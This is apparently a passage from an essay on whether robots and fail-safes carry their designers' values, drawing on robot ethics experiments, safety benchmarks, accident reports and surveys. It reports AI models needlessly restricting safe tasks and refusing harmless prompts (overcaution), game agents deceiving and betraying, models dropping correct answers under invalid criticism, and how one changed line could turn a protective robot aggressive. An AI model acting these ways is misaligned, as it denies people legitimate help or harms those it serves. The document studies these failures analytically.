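Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a protective robot differs little from a harmful one. They had two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, play a guessing game with a right button and a wrong one. The helper robot had the answer. The other robot, again standing in for a person, did not have the answer and set off towards one of the buttons. About once a second, the helper's program predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button.

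The program then scored each result by how far from the wrong button the person would end up. If d is that distance in metres, the score is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

A person on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a person a metre away scores almost 1. The helper carried out the action with the highest score. It waved its arms and pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.

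The program also calculated this score for the helper, and one line of code determined how to use the two scores. In the protective version, that line set the total to the person's score. When the researchers replaced the person's score with the helper's own, the helper went to the right button itself, blocking the person if she was on her way there. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the helper directed her away from the right button and did nothing if she was already going to the wrong one.

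All three versions of the robot predicted equally well what would happen to the person. If knowing what harms people amounted to moral understanding, the aggressive robot would have had as much of it as the protective one. The designers' concern for the person was in the line of code that used the prediction, so the experiment is about whether a machine carries its designers' values. It shows that a machine can lose a value, or acquire the opposite one, without any change in what it can predict about people.

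Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that hackers or unscrupulous manufacturers could corrupt such robots so easily that there are serious doubts about whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. They argue that a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon. This is less clear for simple fail-safes, because changing "r > 10" to "r < 10" in the invented pump rule would make the pump stop at ordinary doses and run at lethal ones, even though the pump has no explicit ethics. But the altered pump would merely fail to prevent harm if someone set a high rate, whereas the altered robot acted to cause harm.

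They also considered making the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 preprint of the paper, a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot keeps running without them. They don't explain the change. A disabled care robot can't harm its patient or bring her medicine, and neither a disabled robot nor one running without ethical rules would stop someone from walking into a hole.

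### From coded rules to written ones

When Winfield, Michael and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. Robot researchers have since turned to models that can read instructions and interpret pictures, so the rules no longer have to be written as code.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave models a list of rules in ordinary English, which they call a constitution, and asked whether a proposed action broke any of them. In one case, a robot cook was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this broke a rule about dealing with hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. The rule mentioned fire and electricity in general, so the model had to connect it to the stove.

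The researchers, at Google DeepMind, also generated dangerous situations from ordinary photographs and hospital injury reports, then had a model write rules to prevent each one. With the best generated constitution, the answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people. Automatically revising one generated constitution raised its agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

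This result weakens the case for inheritance. If machine-generated rules match human judgement better than rules written by people, a system can agree with people without its designers putting their own moral understanding into words. Some of the agreement presumably comes from what the model learned before it read any rules. Sermanet and colleagues say that very short constitutions rely more on the underlying model being well-intended, and that long, detailed ones hold up better if someone has compromised the model. That partly answers Vanderelst and Winfield's worry, although an attacker who can change the model may also be able to change the constitution.

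Unlike a coded rule, a written rule also comes with no guarantee that it will be followed. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) told models about a robot's physical limits, for example that it couldn't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that it could safely handle. Across 164 such tests, the best model broke the stated limit 38.6% of the time and the worst 75%. The pump rule never lets a rate of 11 through by mistake, but it receives the rate as a number. These models had to judge weight and shape from a picture, so some of their errors may have come from misjudging the object. The models are a year old, and their results improved when they had more time to reason.

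### Needless and missed interventions

In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,632 tasks. In each task, a robot has an instruction and sees either one picture (1,092 tasks) or a sequence of pictures (540 tasks). The model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call for a human.

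Their measures roughly count false stops and missed stops. The first column below shows how often a model restricted a safe task. The second shows how often it simply went ahead when the task called for a refusal, a question or a precaution. The third shows how often the whole decision was right, including the explanation of the risk and the next step. All figures are for single pictures.

| Model | Restricted a safe task | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Whole decision right |
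|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 1.2% | 40.8% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 35.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 96.2% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The last two models, both built for robots, show the extremes of the trade-off between wrongly going ahead and wrongly restricting a task. RoboBrain2.0-3B rarely goes ahead wrongly because it restricts almost everything. A program that always refused would do even better on that measure. The leading models are also very cautious. Opus 5.5 never approved a task with a harmful aim, but it restricted about half the safe ones. Many of these restrictions would be mild, such as an unnecessary question, so not all are as serious as stopping a patient's painkiller.

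Training can improve the trade-off between missed interventions and needless restrictions, though the improvement may not carry over to other cases. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on safety examples they had generated. On single pictures, the share of cases in which it wrongly went ahead fell from 64.7% to 7.0%, while needless restrictions rose from 1.9% to 17.4%. It missed interventions at about the same rate as Astra but wrongly restricted far fewer safe tasks. On sequences, the trained model missed no interventions, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks. It also called for a human in 55.6% of the cases that the robot could have fixed by itself, up from 7.1%.

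These results mostly concern agreement with human judgement, but the test also measured whether the models could identify why each response was right. Among the sequences that needed a human, Opus 5.5 called for one about 91% of the time, but it misidentified the danger in about a fifth of those correct calls. Astra made the same number of correct calls and misidentified the danger in 29% of them. In these cases the models chose the same response as the experts without identifying the experts' reason for it. Such errors matter in practice because a person who arrives expecting a spill may not look for an exposed wire.

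The exact figures warrant caution because a video generator made the scenes, since many of the dangers would be unsafe to stage, and GPT-5 graded the explanations and actions. GPT-5 agreed with human graders about 93% of the time. Three more experts labelled 320 tasks without seeing the reference answers, and their majority answer matched the reference for 94.0% of single pictures and 91.7% of sequences. Human disagreement therefore accounts for only a small part of the models' errors.

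### Harmless questions that look harmful

Chatbots also make false stops. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a python process, which means ending a running computer program. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may refuse this one because it contains the words "kill a python". Its developers would have wanted it to answer, since their reason for having it refuse violent requests doesn't apply.

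Measured rates of refusal on harmless prompts depend a great deal on what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) tested two models on 913 harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of such prompts. Mistral-7B, a small model, refused 1.33% of them (about 12), and SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86% (about 17). An automatic detector counted the refusals by comparing the opening of each answer with stock refusal phrases.

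The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to also count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted, or if it dwelt on risks and never addressed the request. A detector that looks for stock phrases would miss many of these answers, and it could wrongly count an answer that opens with an apology and then helps in full. The low rates above may therefore reflect the detector as much as the models, and they are no guide to how larger models behave.

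Even the broader definition doesn't fit every case. Somebody in distress might ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is dangerous. The person may be a parent whose child has just swallowed some, and who needs an answer or an emergency number at once. The person may also be thinking of suicide, and then the safest reply says little about quantities and a lot about where to get help. Raters following their instructions would count that reply as a refusal, but it isn't a false stop. A flat refusal, though, could be wrong for either person. Whoever labels the test has to judge what each of them needs, and a prompt without context may not contain enough information for that.

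### People in danger

Jindal and colleagues tested models on 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos based on hospital injury reports, including emergencies in which a machine has to act quickly to help someone. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The models had to identify the most likely injury, say how severe it could be, and judge how the action would affect the risk.

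The best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, and correctly judged whether it could be severe in 88.7%. They were worse at predicting whether an action would help, which a rescuer also needs to know. The top score was 74% for predicting an action's effect on safety, and 66% for predicting how severe the injury could be afterwards.

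Judging when to intervene was even harder. The researchers asked models to name the last moment in each video when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second of the human raters in 56% of the videos. An error of half a second matters when someone is falling off a ladder, though it may not when a child is chewing a pill.

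These scores are evidence about agreement. They also show how a test of moral judgement can end up measuring perception. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 recognised risks much less accurately in video than in text, with gaps of 27% and 40%, probably because they had more trouble working out what was happening.

### Relevant and irrelevant details

A good moral judgement changes when a relevant detail changes and stays the same otherwise. Sermanet and colleagues wrote questions in which changing a detail should change the answer. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but is a bad idea for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Cui and colleagues similarly paired most of their single pictures with several instructions, so a model couldn't get them all right by reacting to the picture alone.

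They also removed information to find out what the models' answers depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol made 57.4% of its decisions about sequences correctly with all the information, 43.1% without the earlier pictures, and 44.4% with those pictures in the wrong order. So the order of events affected its answers, as it should, since a cup that has just fallen calls for a different response from one that somebody has just picked up. Weaker models were much less sensitive to order. Shuffling the pictures lowered HomeGuard-8B's score only from 20.4% to 19.4%.

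On single pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol made 50.3% of its decisions correctly with the picture and still made 32.3% correctly without it. It could often work out the right response, and even the risk, from the wording of the instruction. Sometimes this is sensible, because an instruction to hurt somebody is wrong whatever the room looks like. But when the danger is in the picture, a model that answers correctly without seeing it is guessing.

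The python question tests the other half, since the word "kill" should not affect the answer. So does the earlier experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun, in which models often gave up correct answers after invalid criticism. Such failures count against the third reading of "inherit" more directly than ordinary mistakes do. A model that misjudges the weight of a box may still understand why dropping it on someone would be wrong, but a model that changes its verdict because a user sounds confident is responding to something irrelevant to the reason for that verdict.

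### Moral models in text games

In a 2023 experiment, Pan and colleagues measured what happens when developers add a moral component to an agent that already pursues another goal. They assembled MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads about a situation and chooses what to do next. They labelled the choices for killing, stealing, deception and other harms. The agents earned points by completing achievements, some of which required harm.

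Some of the agents had an artificial conscience that scored actions for immorality, though a large enough reward could still outweigh those scores. Swoboda and Lauwaert compared the published results and found that the agent with the conscience did less harm than the same agent without it in ten of thirteen categories. It did worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing.

They suggest that deception got worse because the examples used to train the conscience didn't clearly label white lies and lies of omission as wrong. If so, the agent reproduced a gap in other people's labels, even though its builders may well have disapproved of such lies. Swoboda and Lauwaert couldn't check this explanation because they didn't have the data.

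Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to be a good and moral person. The instruction reduced harm in every category except deception, which got marginally worse. Adding an instruction not to care about achievements produced the most moral agent, so part of the harm came from the conflict between acting morally and winning. For a shutdown mechanism, this is a reason to examine what else the system is rewarded for, as well as the rule for stopping.

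The game results support the claim that a machine can carry a value, since adding the moral component made the agents behave better in most respects. They are weaker evidence of agreement, because fewer harmful acts overall doesn't show that the agent made the right choice in any particular scene. They also provide little evidence of understanding, because the moral component assigns a number to a sentence describing an action, and the agent subtracts a penalty from its expected reward.

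### What agreement is evidence of

When a mechanism agrees with human judgement in a test, that is good evidence that it will agree in similar cases. If it gets 300 randomly chosen cases right without an error, we can be about 95% confident that it errs in less than 1% of cases of that kind, because a mechanism that erred 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a nurse, a language model or a line of code.

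That also makes the result weaker evidence of understanding. The Helsinki pumps caught all 32 tenfold errors in their test by comparing a rate with a fixed number. Susan and Michael Anderson have proposed a test in which ethicists say whether they agree with a machine's decisions. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report that five ethicists agreed with the Andersons' system between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the topic. A table of the ethicists' opinions could have scored at least as well.

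As an example with invented numbers, suppose we think a model is equally likely to understand the reasons for stopping or to have only learned which words tend to go with danger. If either kind of model would be right 95% of the time on familiar cases, a correct answer to one leaves the odds even. But suppose that on unfamiliar cases where the usual words are misleading, a model that understands the reasons would be right 90% of the time and the other kind only 30%. One correct answer would then raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 75%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 90%. Most test questions resemble the familiar cases, partly because people find those easier to write and to agree about.

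It also matters which part of a problem the machine has solved. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical machine that watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar, and offers insulin when it reaches a set level. Estimating blood sugar from video is very hard, but the ethical part is trivial because somebody has already chosen the level. Such a machine could agree with doctors almost all the time, and nearly all of that agreement would be due to its estimates and to whoever set the level.

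A more informative test of the language model that decides whether to stop the invented pump would use the dying patient's chart. The testers could change his room number, then his name, and then his prognosis, so that he was expected to recover from surgery. Only the change in prognosis should make the model reconsider the 14 mg. If the model passed many such tests, with details its developers had never thought to include, its decisions would be harder to explain as responses to a list of cues. The evidence would still cover only the kinds of detail that the testers thought to change.

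## Accident reports and service records of fail-safes

Accidents often depend on details that no tester thought to change. In service, a fail-safe can act on a wrong reading of the situation, enter a safe state that isn't safe in that case, or rely on a wrong assumption about who would be dangerous. Better sensors can correct a wrong reading, but they can't reveal that the designers chose a bad safe state or trusted the wrong person.

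### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and a Nissan with a human driver crossed an intersection in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, the taxi set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

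That second movement was a fail-safe. Cruise's engineers didn't want a car to sit in traffic after a crash, so after some collisions the software made it pull over to the edge of the road. Engineers call this stop a "minimal risk condition". After other collisions the car stayed where it was. The software selected one of these responses partly by working out which side of the car had been hit.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and published a redacted version of its analysis (Cruise, 2024). Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but a map error caused the software to reject the spot. A side camera showed the pedestrian's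 legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

The car stopped only because one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A fail-safe for mechanical faults therefore limited the injury by coincidence, much as the motor cut-out in the hypothetical pump might protect a patient.

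Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault that could have contributed. The car had lost track of the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but Cruise's engineers had written the collision software to treat anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The car still pulled over after a collision that its software had classified as one that might have hurt somebody. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

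Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop, which may not minimise risk. He thinks the car should have waited for Cruise's remote assistants before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. He suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise, when its robotaxis stalled and blocked streets, contributed to the hurry.

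Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software and describes an update that would have kept the car still. It also estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of driving that far without meeting the problem is about 61% at one collision per 10 million miles and about 95% at one per 100 million, so road testing alone would probably not have found it.

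### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

A blackout two years later showed what can go wrong when cars do wait for remote assistants. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs hundreds of robotaxis there, had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe.

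According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped at the edge of an intersection and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo accepts that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and the city had advised people to stay at home.

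Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 5 a minute, and nobody waits long. In a blackout they send 15, so the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are standing still, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Each car is doing what its designers would want a single unsure car to do. The designers had allowed for a dark traffic signal, but not for thousands of them on the same day.

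A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that it also promised a software update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. The update shifts the cars back towards acting without a person's approval, the direction in which Cruise had erred. The two corrections are compatible, because there is much more reason for a car to wait after it has just hit something than at a dark traffic light, but a designer who had studied only one of the incidents could easily draw the wrong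 general rule.

### Circuit breakers that sped up a fall

China's stock-market regulator introduced a new fail-safe at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5% in a day, trading would halt for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7%, the market would close until the next day. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator wanted to give investors time to cool off and protect them from hasty decisions. It also hoped to dampen the effect of automated trading and gain time in technical emergencies.

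Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) reports that the circuit breaker halted trading on its first day, Monday 4 January, at 1:12 in the afternoon. Trading resumed 15 minutes later but ended for the day at 1:33, after only about six minutes. On Thursday, trading halted at around 9:42 in the morning and ended at around 10, half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker late that night.

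The reading was correct, since the index had fallen by 5% and then by 7%. The problem was the safe state, a closed market, which keeps prices from falling but also prevents people from selling. Investors who saw a closure coming therefore hurried to sell first, which the regulator called a "magnet effect".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor needs cash this week and expects her shares to be 4% cheaper tomorrow if the market closes early today. When she puts the chance of a closure at 10%, waiting costs her 0.4% on average, and she may well hold on. Once the index has fallen by 5%, she puts the chance at 60%, so waiting costs her 2.4% on average and she sells. Her sale pushes the index slightly closer to the 7% fall that would close the market, which gives everyone else more reason to sell. A trigger that designers chose as a sign of panic can therefore help cause it.

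*China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (Fortune, 2016) cites analysts who said the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The research firm IHS Global Insight found that the halts would have gone off 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, according to *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2016). The regulator could have calculated this from old prices before it set the thresholds. But those prices couldn't have revealed the magnet effect, because traders in 2015 weren't yet trading under the threat of a closure.

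It is hard to say how much harm the mechanism did. By the Thursday, share prices had fallen by 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2016). The regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. Shanghai rose by about 2% the day after the suspension, which fits the regulator's explanation, but a 2% rise could have many other causes.

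### The cockpit door that kept the captain out

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, manufacturers fitted cockpit doors with locks to keep attackers out. On 24 March 2015, one of those locks prevented the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from re-entering the cockpit while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The report by France's air accident investigators, BEA (2016), explains how the lock worked. To enter, a crew member typed a code on a keypad outside, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. The pilots could check a camera image of the door and unlock it with a switch. In case the pilots were unconscious, the designers had included an emergency code that opened the door after 15 seconds unless somebody in the cockpit responded. But if a pilot moved the switch to "lock", the keypad stopped working for five minutes,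 and the pilot could repeat this as often as he liked.

The system distinguished between a pilot who couldn't answer and one who refused. The designers assumed that a refusal meant an attacker was outside, which would nearly always be true. They didn't provide for a pilot who was himself the danger.

The captain left the cockpit half an hour into the flight. Within about 30 seconds, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad to ask for entry. The recorder then picked up knocking, muffled voices, and violent blows on the cockpit door, which was designed to stop bullets. The aircraft hit the mountainside about ten minutes after the co-pilot changed the target altitude. The flight recorder showed no failure in any aircraft system that could have contributed to the crash.

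Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* reported that the BEA made 11 safety recommendations, which dealt with pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and support for pilots. The BEA did not recommend a different cockpit door. Its investigators still considered an attack from outside the cockpit the greater threat, FlightGlobal reported, and thought no lock could guard against threats from both sides, according to TravelMole's *Report on Germanwings disaster calls for tougher pilot checks* (2016).

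They seem to be right about the lock, because somebody has to have the final say over the door. If it is a person in the cabin, hijackers can threaten that person until the door opens. If it is a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot who means harm can shut everyone else out. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, which doesn't change the lock but makes it less likely that a dangerous person will be alone behind it. The BEA didn't recommend this rule either, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should pilots have to go through tougher medical screenings?*

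The best evidence about the co-pilot was in his medical records. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment and then signed him off work for 19 days, a period that included the day of the flight. Nobody passed the sick-leave certificate on to Germanwings.

### A system that pulls aircraft up

The Germanwings aircraft had a safety system that could detect the mountain, but like the aircraft warnings among Moor's examples of implicit ethical agents, it could only warn. It sounded "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up, Pull Up" for the last 25 seconds of the flight.

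American F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. Its designers wanted to prevent a common cause of pilot deaths. Hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose all sense of which way is up, and he may then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

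The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those trials had been independent, they would support 95% confidence that the system fails in less than about 0.18% of such cases. The evidence is weaker than that because each flight contributed about 16 pull-ups, with the same aircraft and much the same weather.

The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in September 2014. That November and December, when installation had just begun, two F-16 pilots died in crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Within four months of its introduction, the system had saved two other pilots. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit display video of the system rescuing a pilot who had passed out, its fourth confirmed save.

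The count of pilots and aircraft saved has since grown. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type, but that figure is a claim about capability rather than a measured result from service.

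A pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog. This suits the danger well, because the pilot who most needs the pull-up has passed out and can't cancel it. The override also lets a conscious pilot fly low for a good reason. But the design relies on the pilot wanting to live. On the Germanwings flight, a similar system would have depended on the co-pilot not using the override.

Auto GCAS probably works so well because its trigger closely matches what its designers care about. Hardly any pilot wants to fly a working aircraft into a hillside, whereas a patient may well need a high dose of a painkiller. A needless pull-up can still do harm, such as spoiling an attack or exposing the aircraft to enemy fire, but usually far less than a crash would.

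The people who approved the system had a financial reason as well as the aim of saving pilots' lives. Air Combat Command reports that the researcher whose work persuaded the Air Force had calculated that every dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. As with the pump rule, the software would be the same whichever reason led them to approve it.

### Better sensing or better understanding

Only better sensing and prediction could have prevented the robotaxi's first collision with the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had just landed in its lane, but it began 0.25 seconds before. Even a human driver who cared about her safety would probably have hit her, since people need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. The map error was also purely an information problem.

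It is less clear that the dragging was a sensing failure. Accurate sensing would have prevented it, because the software would have recorded a frontal impact and kept the car still. But a person with equally poor information would also have stayed still. Someone who understands why it is terrible to run a person over, and who may have just done it, gets out and looks. She doesn't move the car, because she doesn't know where the person is. The robotaxi's software acted on its best guess about the impact, and its uncertainty about the pedestrian's position did not stop it from moving the car.

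The car could have done the right thing without any moral understanding. Cruise's engineers could have written a rule that after hitting a possible person the car must not move until somebody has checked, which is roughly what Koopman recommends. The rule would sometimes be wrong, for example if the car had stopped on a railway line, but the engineers already understood everything they needed to write it. They wanted the pull-over to reduce the risk of a second crash, but in van de Poel's terms it did not realise the value they intended.

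Waymo's cars had recognised the dark signals, so better cameras wouldn't have helped much. A considerate driver who had stopped in the middle of a junction to be safe would soon notice that she was holding everybody up, and would drive on when she could, because she knows what her stop was for. Moral understanding might therefore have cleared some of the junctions. It wouldn't have shortened the queue for remote staff, which was a capacity problem that Waymo could have predicted with simple arithmetic.

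Neither remedy fits the circuit breaker. The regulator had an accurate index and decent reasons for protecting investors, but it did not know how investors would behave once they could see a closure coming. A person can care a great deal about others and still predict their behaviour badly, and the same would be true of a machine.

Better sensing at the cockpit door would have achieved very little. The door already had a camera, but the co-pilot controlled the lock, so even a perfect picture of the captain would not have opened it. A guard with the power to open the door could have done better. She would have seen the captain hammering to get in, felt the aircraft descending, and known that the lock existed to protect the passengers. Like the park keeper who lets the ambulance in, she could have set the rule aside to serve its purpose.

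Moral understanding could in principle have prevented this disaster, but if a captain can persuade a guard to open the door, a hijacker with a good story can deceive him too. Wang, Yue and Sun's experiment suggests that a hijacker might also persuade a language model. The lock is valuable largely because nobody outside can talk their way past it. The BEA knew that the lock had kept the captain out on flight 9525 and still did not recommend changing it. This is some evidence that the designers made a defensible choice about whom to trust, even though they were wrong about this co-pilot.

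Auto GCAS has saved about a dozen people, though it has no understanding. Its record supports the view that a coded fail-safe can reflect its designers' concern for safety and match their judgement in almost every case that arises, provided the cases are as uniform as those Auto GCAS handles.

### What the records leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often fail-safes go wrong, because investigators study a robotaxi's pull-over when somebody gets hurt, but nobody writes a long report when a car moves out of traffic after a scrape and nothing else happens. Some successes are impossible to count. Cockpit locks may have discouraged many hijackers since 2001, but accident files don't include people who gave up the idea before trying.

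The count for Auto GCAS has the opposite bias, because it includes saves but not needless pull-ups. Counting a save also depends partly on judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when an unconscious pilot is diving at the ground but harder when the pilot might have recovered a second later. And the totals come from organisations that developed Auto GCAS.

Hindsight makes accidents look easier to foresee than they were. Cruise employees used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash, which sounds callous now that it has happened. But if engineers could list 1,000 equally strange sequences of events, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, they should expect about one to happen every year, and afterwards it will look like the one they should have prepared for. This excuses them for not predicting the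 particular crash, but not for a fail-safe that behaves badly whenever something strange happens, because something strange is quite likely to happen over a whole year.

The investigators' independence varies too. The BEA is a public body, but the co-pilot's relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse an interview, and the investigators couldn't reach an unambiguous diagnosis. The explanation for the backlog during the power cut comes from Waymo itself. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on data Cruise supplied. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Smith (2024) observed that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light.

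Some of their findings are more credible for that reason, because Exponent had little to gain by writing that an alert human driver would not have driven on. Quinn Emanuel likewise reported that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, and that those who briefed the regulators never pointed it out. They played a video, or tried to play it over a bad internet connection, and waited for questions.

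## Surveys of designers and the public

The Cruise employees who called such a crash an "insane hypothetical" may have thought like most engineers, like most people in San Francisco, or like neither group. If a fail-safe inherited anyone's moral understanding, it would be that of the few people who designed it. A patient or a pedestrian could fairly ask how much those people have in common with everyone else, and surveys can answer part of that question.

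### How AI practitioners rank values

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared survey responses from three groups in the United States: a sample of 743 people matched to the census on age, race, income and other traits; 755 crowdworkers (people paid small sums for online tasks such as labelling data for AI models); and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed anyone who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 respondents remained, respectively.

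Each person read a list of 12 values with short explanations and picked the five most important for AI systems. If people had picked at random, about 42% would have chosen each value. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of privacy, performance and accountability. The crowdworkers gave similar answers, though they picked accountability less often. The practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They may still consider safety important, since each person could pick only five values.

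In a second task, which avoided that problem, people rated values one at a time, on a five-point scale, for a particular system, such as one that predicts disease for a clinic. Practitioners still rated safety lower than the public did, but only by about 0.06 on a measure where the baseline rating was 0.80. They rated autonomy, defined in the survey as giving people choices and control over their lives, no lower than the public did. The type of system, the group a person belonged to, and her background and politics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, so whether someone builds AI for a living is a weak predictor of how much she cares about safety.

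Women and black respondents gave most values higher ratings. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, while black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these differences explain about 15% of the gap between the practitioners' lower ratings and the representative sample's. If so, hiring more women and black people would bring designers only slightly closer to the public.

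In the third task, people chose which of two conflicting values the developers should put first, answering questions such as "Should they prioritize privacy or performance?" Most people in every group put safety above autonomy. The survey's explanation of safety covered physical, emotional and psychological harm, so a pump limit that no nurse can override would also fail on safety if it left a dying patient in pain. Two people could therefore both choose safety and still disagree about whether to stop the patient's pump. Jakesch and colleagues mention critics who say that broad principles sometimes win agreement by hiding conflicts like this one.

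The practitioner sample is also the weakest of the three. Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI may well care more about it than their colleagues do. If so, the true gap in ratings is larger.

The survey also covered what practitioners value, which may differ from what they build. A questionnaire could have recorded the pump designers' concern for dying patients, but it couldn't have shown that the concern was missing from the code.

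A survey cannot settle who is right. Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that safety should come before autonomy just because their respondents said so. Unless moral relativism is true, a majority of the public or of engineers can be wrong about such questions.

### Experts and the public on risk and control

In 2025, Pew Research Center published a larger comparison, *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence*. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and separately surveyed people with expertise in AI.

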